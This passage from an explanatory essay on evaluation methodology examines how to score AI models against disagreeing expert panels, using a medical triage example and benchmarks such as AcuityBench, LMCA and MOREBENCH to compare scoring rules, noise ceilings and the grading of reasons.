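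Variation also lets people choose the answer they want. In the red-card experiment, about 14% of the agent's analyses did not answer yes. Someone who wanted that result and ran ten analyses would have a 78% chance of getting it at least once (1 − 0.86¹⁰) and could publish it without mentioning the others. The published analysis might contain no mistake, so a reviewer who checked only that analysis would have no grounds to reject it.

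People could always do this, but AI has made it much cheaper. Gao and Xiao's three rounds with 150 agents cost $1,558, or about $3.50 per analysis, while the original study took roughly 27 person-years. Bertran and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their exact prompts and show the results of many reasonable analyses. If researchers also commit to the number of runs in advance and report every one, they can't quietly discard the inconvenient ones. However, their choice of model and prompt, made before the first run, can still favor one result.

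Gao and Xiao have one agent list the reasonable choices in a study and another reject the invalid ones. They then run a planned set of combinations of the remaining choices. They ran 1,755 analyses across ten published papers, and the published conclusion held up in 0% to 78% of the valid analyses, depending on the paper and the outcome. A reader can then see which choices a conclusion depends on and argue about whether they were right, which isn't possible with a single favorable run.

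## Scoring answers against a range of expert opinion

After measuring how experts answer a question, an evaluator still needs a rule for scoring a model's answers, and different rules can rank the same systems in opposite orders. In the triage example, 20% of the physicians recommended seeing a doctor within a week, 50% recommended seeing one within 24 hours, and 30% recommended the emergency department. System A's runs split the same way, System B always recommended seeing a doctor within 24 hours, and System C spread its runs over all four options, including home care, which no physician recommended.

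### Five scores for the same runs

Total variation distance is the share of a model's runs that would have to change for its answers to match the panel's:

TV = ½ Σ |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|

Here *p*ₖ is the share of runs that give answer *k*, and *q*ₖ is the share of physicians who do. System A's distance is 0. Half of System B's runs would have to change, so its distance is 0.5. Six of System C's twenty runs would have to change, so its distance is 0.3.

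Wasserstein distance also counts how far each run has to move. Ten of System B's runs would each move one level, four down and six up, for a total of 10 steps across 20 runs, or 0.5 per run. Six of System C's runs would each move two levels, four from home care to 24 hours and two from a week to the emergency department. That is 12 steps, or 0.6 per run, so System C is now farther from the panel than System B.

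This calculation treats every step as equally serious. If the step between 24 hours and the emergency department counted three times as much as the others, System B's distance would be 1.1 and System C's 0.8, and the order would reverse again. Evaluators should therefore decide how much each step counts on medical grounds before they see any scores.

Script concordance credit, which comes from medical exams, divides an option's votes by the votes for the most popular option. An answer of 24 hours earns 10/10, the emergency department 6/10, a week 4/10 and home care nothing. System B therefore averages 1.0, System A 0.76 and System C 0.54.

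The last two scores are simpler. One is the chance that two runs give different answers, which doesn't depend on the physicians' answers. The other is the share of runs that give an answer no physician chose.

| Score | System A | System B | System C | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | A, C, B |
| Wasserstein distance | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | A, B, C |
| Script concordance credit | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.54 | B, A, C |
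| Chance that two runs differ | 0.62 | 0 | 0.74 | B, A, C |
| Runs with an answer no physician chose | 0% | 0% | 20% | A and B tie, then C |

Each ranking follows from a view of what the model should do. Both distances suit a model that should reproduce the answers of a population of physicians, and they differ only in whether an answer far from the experts' answers counts as worse than a close one. Script concordance credit suits a model that should act like one physician and give the answer with the most support. The chance that two runs differ suits an institution that must give every patient the same advice. The last score suits someone who will accept any answer that at least one expert would give.

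A distance of exactly zero, like System A's, would be unlikely in practice. Suppose physicians and a model each choose between two options with 50% probability. If we draw 20 answers from each, the average total variation distance between the samples is about 0.13, even though the underlying probabilities are identical. With five answers from each, it is about 0.25. An evaluator should calculate this baseline before calling a distance large.

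### Script concordance testing

Bernard Charlin and colleagues at the University of Montreal introduced the script concordance test in 2000 to test medical judgment in cases where experts disagree. A "script" is the organized knowledge of an illness that clinicians are thought to compare with a patient's case. Each question describes a patient, suggests a diagnosis or treatment, and then adds a new fact. The examinee rates how the fact changes the likelihood of the diagnosis or the merit of the treatment, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The credit for each rating depends on how a panel of experienced physicians answered the same question.

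People with more training do better on the test. Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009), in *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, reported average scores of 51.6 for medical students, 71.2 for residents (physicians in specialist training) and 76.7 for specialists. This only partly supports the test, because if experienced physicians share a habit that has no medical basis, residents will pick it up too, and their scores will rise.

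The test's reliability also looks good. Lambert and colleagues found a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90, and *The validity and reliability of script concordance test in otolaryngology residency training* lists values between 0.74 and 0.82 from other specialties. But Cronbach's alpha is the general form of KR-20, the coefficient Zhu criticized, so it too depends on how much the examinees differ, and a group that ranges from students to specialists differs a great deal. Lambert and colleagues also cut the test from 90 questions to 70 before calculating alpha.

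McCoy and colleagues turned the test into a benchmark for AI, with 750 questions from ten medical datasets, nine of them previously unreleased. They compared the models with 1,070 students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians, who have finished their training. In their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, GPT-4o scored highest of four models at 63.6%, while o1-preview, a model trained to reason step by step, scored 58.5%. The published version covered ten models. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* lists its scores as 67.8% for OpenAI's o3, 63.9% for GPT-4o and 52.1% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best models matched or beat students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. All of these models are now old, so the ranking against physicians may not hold for current ones.

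McCoy and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to overconfidence. Models trained for reasoning chose −2 and +2 too often and failed to identify facts that should have changed nothing. Some of this may come from models using the scale differently than panelists do. If 12 panelists answer +1, five answer +2 and three answer 0, a model that answers +2 agrees with 17 of the 20 about the direction but earns only 5/12 of a mark.

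*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by giving partial credit for near misses. Its 194 cases, written from real emergency room notes, present evidence in stages, and the model updates several competing diagnoses at each stage. The score is a weighted kappa, in which an answer one point from the physicians' counts as a quarter of the largest possible disagreement. But the answer key has only one number for each item, because two physicians rated it and a third settled their differences. The first two chose the same number only 52.6% of the time, so the key leaves out a lot of disagreement that the original scoring would have shown.

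The main objection to script concordance credit is that it rewards answers that match a panel's mistakes. Boberg and colleagues wrote a psychiatric case to meet the criteria for schizophrenia, but obsessive-compulsive disorder was the more popular answer. It would earn full credit and schizophrenia 0.90, so if Boberg and colleagues are right about the case, the wrong answer would get the highest mark.

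Checking the panelists' reasons before counting their votes would help. If two of the four physicians who recommended seeing a doctor within a week had overlooked a symptom, an evaluator could drop their votes, and the credit for that answer would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. Such a check requires panelists to write down their reasons, and it won't catch a mistake that the checkers also make.

### AcuityBench

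*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) is a test with almost the same four options as the triage example. Its 914 cases come from five public datasets and include forum posts, messages to clinics and written case descriptions. For 667 of them, the researchers collected new ratings from 20 emergency physicians, five per case. Physicians could choose one level, or two adjacent levels if both were defensible, which is a limited form of response set.

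The researchers then separated clear cases from ambiguous ones. They squared the number of levels between each pair of physicians' answers, counting overlapping answers as zero, and called a case ambiguous if the average over all pairs was above 0.75. This rule classed 217 cases as ambiguous. A panel that splits three to two between neighboring levels has an average of 0.6, so it counts as a consensus. So if three physicians choose 24 hours and two choose the emergency department, a model that recommends the emergency department is marked wrong.

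Linzmayer and colleagues ran 12 models five times on each case. For the ambiguous cases they measured the distance from the physicians with Wasserstein distance and with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ignores the order of the options as total variation does. With *m*ₖ as the average of *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ, it is

JSD = ½ Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *m*ₖ) + ½ Σ *q*ₖ ln(*q*ₖ / *m*ₖ)

It is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no answer in common. In the triage example, it is 0 for System A, 0.22 for System B and 0.09 for System C. Total variation ranks the systems in the same order.

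The two measures also ranked the real models differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the fourth-lowest divergence (0.252) but the highest Wasserstein distance (0.957). Its share of answers for each option matched the physicians' about as closely as other models' did, but its misplaced answers were farther from the physicians' answers.

Neither measure tracked competence. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that got only 58% of the clear cases right, came second on divergence and tied for first on Wasserstein distance. Claude Opus 4.7, which got 85% of them right, came seventh and eighth. An unreliable model may resemble a divided panel simply because its answers are scattered. The gaps between models are also small given samples of only five runs and five physicians.

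Pooling the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced the divergence to 0.191, lower than for any single model. But more than half of the pooled answers still agreed in 91.2% of the ambiguous cases, and on average they were about a third of a level more urgent than the physicians'. Linzmayer and colleagues conclude that the models are far more certain than physicians. This is probably true, but their selection of cases exaggerates the difference. They picked these 217 cases because five physicians disagreed, and some of those disagreements will have come from slips or an unusual draw of physicians, so five new physicians would probably disagree less on the same cases.

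The answer format also affects scores. When Claude Opus 4.7 replied freely instead of picking a letter, its accuracy on clear cases fell from 85% to 72%, and the share of replies that were not urgent enough rose from 7% to 26%. Models often opened with softer advice, such as calling a doctor, and mentioned the emergency department only later. A score based on forced choices may therefore not reflect the advice patients would receive.

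### Replacing one expert with a model

Another way to score a model is to substitute its answers for those of a panel member. Linzmayer and colleagues replaced one physician's answer at a time with the model's most common answer and checked whether the panel's median changed. It changed in 32% to 39% of the substitutions, depending on the model. Agreement within the panel rose slightly with most models, by up to 0.10 on Krippendorff's alpha.

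It is hard to tell whether 32% is a lot, because AcuityBench compared the models with one another and not with a substitute physician, who would also change some medians. In the triage example, if we draw panels of five from a profession that splits 20–50–30 and replace one member with another physician, the median changes about 16% of the time. If the substitute always answers "within 24 hours", the median changes only 11% of the time. AcuityBench's rates are higher because its ambiguous panels disagree more, and a new physician would change those medians more often too.

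Using only a model's most common answer also hides its inconsistency. Systems A and B both answer "within 24 hours" most often. System C has a tie between 24 hours and a week, and if ties go to the more urgent option, as in AcuityBench's accuracy scores, it also enters the panel as "within 24 hours". The test would then give all three systems the same result.

The alternative annotator test, which Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed in 2025, does compare the model with the person it replaces. It needs at least three people who have labeled the same items. For each item, the evaluator sets one person aside and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the others, with ties counting for both. The model beats that person if

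share of items where the model does at least as well > share where the person does at least as well − ε

and a significance test confirms it. The margin ε reflects the fact that models are cheaper than people, and Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts. A model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose the twenty physicians and the three systems answered hundreds of messages, all with the same splits as the triage example.

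| | Model does at least as well | Physician does at least as well | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 69% | 69% | Passes |
| System B | 100% | 50% | Passes |
| System C | 46% | 81% | Fails |

System C would need more than 61% to pass. No one outscores System B, because no answer has more support than "within 24 hours". A physician who notices something the others missed scores lower than System B whenever she departs from the majority. The test therefore shows whether a model could replace a typical panel member, which is useful for routine labeling, but not whether it could replace the member whose dissent was correct.

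Matching how well experts agree with each other is also easier when they agree poorly. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) had a second panel of physicians rescore 30 hospital cases that a first panel had already scored. The rank correlation between the panels was 0.40 for the main diagnosis and 0.11 for the list of alternative diagnoses. A jury of AI models agreed with the first panel more closely than the second panel did on every measure. However, the researchers had calibrated the jury, which may have given it an advantage, and a correlation as low as 0.11 is easy to exceed.

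### Noise ceilings

When expert ratings contain noise, even a perfect model can't match them completely. The highest score it could be expected to get is called the noise ceiling. On LMCA, the dataset of rated philosophical arguments, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the average of the experts' ratings, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between experts that a model with the best possible judgment would score about 85.

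To see where such a ceiling comes from, suppose each expert rating is the argument's true quality plus independent noise. A model that knew the true quality would have a correlation with the ratings of

ceiling = √(variance of true quality / variance of ratings)

A ceiling of 0.85 implies that true quality accounts for 0.85², or 72%, of the variance, and noise for the other 28%. Averaging two such ratings per argument would halve the noise variance and raise the ceiling to about 0.92. But LMCA has 2,140 ratings for 1,461 arguments, so most have only one.

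The ceiling of the whole Conceptual Reasoning Index is the weighted average of its three tests' ceilings, and those of the other two tests are at or near 100:

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Claude Opus 5 scored 73.6 on LMCA in August 2026, which is 26 points below 100 but about 17 below the best possible score. Cooper and colleagues loosely expected models to approach that ceiling about a year later.

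More careful ratings also improve the best achievable score. In the 2025 paper on the dataset, Cooper and colleagues measured distance from the ratings, so lower is better. They estimated that a perfect rater would have a distance of 0.126 from Emery Cooper's first ratings and 0.079 from her rechecked ratings. GPT-5, then the best model, had a distance of 0.206 from the first ratings. Comparing that with zero instead of 0.126 would have made the model's errors look much larger than they were.

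The choice of scoring rule affects how much the noise matters. Cooper and colleagues warn that squared error rewards hedged ratings. Suppose experts rate every argument 0 or 1 and a model identifies the right rating 80% of the time. Its mean squared error is 0.20 if it answers 0 or 1, but only 0.16 if it answers 0.2 or 0.8 instead, even though its judgment of the arguments is no better. Only a few leading models beat always guessing the dataset's average on this measure.

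One scoring rule compares two critiques of the same position and penalizes a model for ranking them in the wrong order, in proportion to the gap between the expert's ratings. Reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 adds a penalty of only 0.02, which makes sense because the expert might have reversed them on another day. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* applies the same idea to training, with a penalty that grows with the distance between the model's rating and the expert's. Rankings, like correlations, don't show whether a model's ratings are all too high or too low by the same amount.

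### When a model is better than its experts

A noise ceiling based on agreement between experts accounts only for errors they don't share. If all of LMCA's raters make the same mistake about an argument, their ratings still agree, so the mistake doesn't lower the estimated ceiling. A model that makes the same mistake then scores higher on that argument than a model that avoids it.

Suppose experts write a key for 100 yes-or-no questions and get 10 of them wrong. A perfect model scores 90. Another model repeats the experts' ten mistakes and makes five of its own, so it scores 95. Such errors in the key hardly affect the ranking when models are much worse than the experts, but they can decide it once models approach the experts' level. If a model scores well above a carefully estimated ceiling, it has probably learned the raters' habits, or the ceiling was too low.

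A model can also outscore experts without being better than they are. On the triage message, the average physician earns a script concordance credit of 0.76 against the panel because half of the physicians hold a minority view. System A earns the same credit, while System B earns 1.0 just by giving the majority's answer. Lambert's specialists averaged 76.7 for a similar reason, and a model that only predicted the most popular answer could outscore all of them.

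Comparisons between models and experts also have to use the same questions for both. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of arguments in which experts marked the flawed sentences, reports that reviewers agreed on 79.9% of sentences about surgery and 80.3% of those about law. But it tested models only on sentences where the reviewers had agreed. If a model got 85% of those right, that would not mean the model had beaten the reviewers' 80%, because the test left out the sentences they disagreed on.

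Experts can find out directly who is right by reexamining the cases where they and the model disagree, without knowing which answers are the model's. They should also recheck a sample of the cases where they agree. Emery Cooper revisited her biggest disagreements with the strongest AI raters, which surely removed some errors from LMCA. But if a rater revisits only her disagreements with models, her corrections tend to move her ratings toward theirs, and the errors she shares with the models remain.

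In a small test of this kind in AcuityBench, an emergency physician who had not been on the panel judged 20 of the most disputed cases. The physician agreed with GPT-5.4's answer in ten of them and with the panel's median in six. With 20 cases the difference could easily be due to chance, and GPT-5.4 had been given the panel's ratings before it answered. The result is still a reason to doubt that the median of five physicians' ratings is a good enough answer key for such cases.

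### Scoring the reasons

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by scoring an answer's reasons instead of its conclusion. LMCA includes a supposed proof that facts alone can establish what someone ought to do. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, its second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Two of the critiques reject the proof. The first claims that the first premise already contains an "ought", which is wrong because the premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. The second points out that the second premise implicitly makes a moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. A rule that scored only the conclusion would have rated the two critiques equally, but three experts gave the first overall scores between 0 and 0.05 and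 the second between 0.95 and 1.

When people disagree about a conclusion, the reasons are also easier to score fairly than the conclusion itself. For *MOREBENCH* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. A criterion might require an answer to identify a particular consideration or explain how it weighs against another. To check that the criteria didn't favor one conclusion, two groups of experts wrote strong arguments for opposite choices in 30 cases. The groups' average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, which is not a significant difference.

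That result is weaker than it looks. The researchers assigned the first group's conclusions at random, so both groups would have had similar averages even if the criteria strongly favored one side in every case. To detect this bias, they would need to compare the two scores within each case. If one side gets 0.8 and the other 0.3, the criteria for that case are biased, whichever group wrote the higher-scoring argument.

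The review of GPT-5.4's answers shows that a reviewer can rate a model's reasoning highly and still disagree with its conclusion. For the same 20 cases, the emergency physician rated how well the model had identified the source of the uncertainty. The ratings averaged 4.75 out of 5, and none was below 4, even in the ten cases where the physician disagreed with the model's recommendation. In one of those ten, a patient had pupils of unequal size after a blow to the head. The physician and the model both identified whether the difference was new as the key question, but the physician chose the emergency department and the model chose home care.

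Scoring only the reasons would give that answer top marks, but the patient would have stayed at home with a possible brain injury. Home care was perhaps defensible if the difference was old, but nobody knew whether it was, so the model should have found out or recommended caution. The ratings also come from one physician, who saw no deliberately poor explanations for comparison.

GPT-5.4 might have inferred the uncertainty from the panel's split votes instead of the case. To test this, Linzmayer and colleagues took 40 cases on which physicians had been unanimous and gave the model fictitious votes that disagreed. It still gave the physicians' answer in 18 of 20 home-care cases and 14 of 20 emergencies. They conclude that it relied mainly on the medical facts. But it gave a less urgent answer in six emergencies. It might have missed some of these without the fictitious votes, but evaluators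 still shouldn't show a model the panel's votes before asking for its judgment.

Fluent writing can mislead a model that grades the reasons for an answer. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* examined 100 critiques that an expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Before training, Qwen 3.6-27B scored 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones at 0.9 or higher. After training on expert ratings, it scored none of the 100 that high. In the dataset's example of a failure, Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken critique about Aunt Dahlia 0.9. Evaluators who score reasons should therefore test the grader on well-written bad arguments.

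### Reporting validity, range and consistency separately

No single number can show whether a model's replies are sound, whether they convey the range of expert opinion, and whether they stay the same from run to run. A report on the triage example could instead look like this, if we suppose that physicians checked the facts and reasoning of every reply without seeing the panel's votes:

| | System A | System B | System C |
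|---|---|---|---|
| **Validity:** replies that pass the check | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| **Range:** defensible options in a typical reply | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| **Range:** total variation and Wasserstein distance from the panel | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.6 |
| **Consistency:** chance that two runs recommend different options | 0.62 | 0 | 0.74 |

Adding these rows together would let a model that gives unsound advice raise its total by giving the same advice every time. A better method is to set a minimum for validity, then compare the systems that meet it on the row that fits the use: the second row for advice to patients, the distances for simulating a survey of physicians, and the last row for a clinic that has to treat patients equally.

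The report should also state who the experts were, how often they changed their own answers, the expected score for a perfect model, and a margin of error for each figure. System B gave the same answer in all twenty runs, but a model that gives some other answer in 13% of its runs would still produce twenty identical answers about 6% of the time (0.87²⁰), so System B may not be perfectly consistent.
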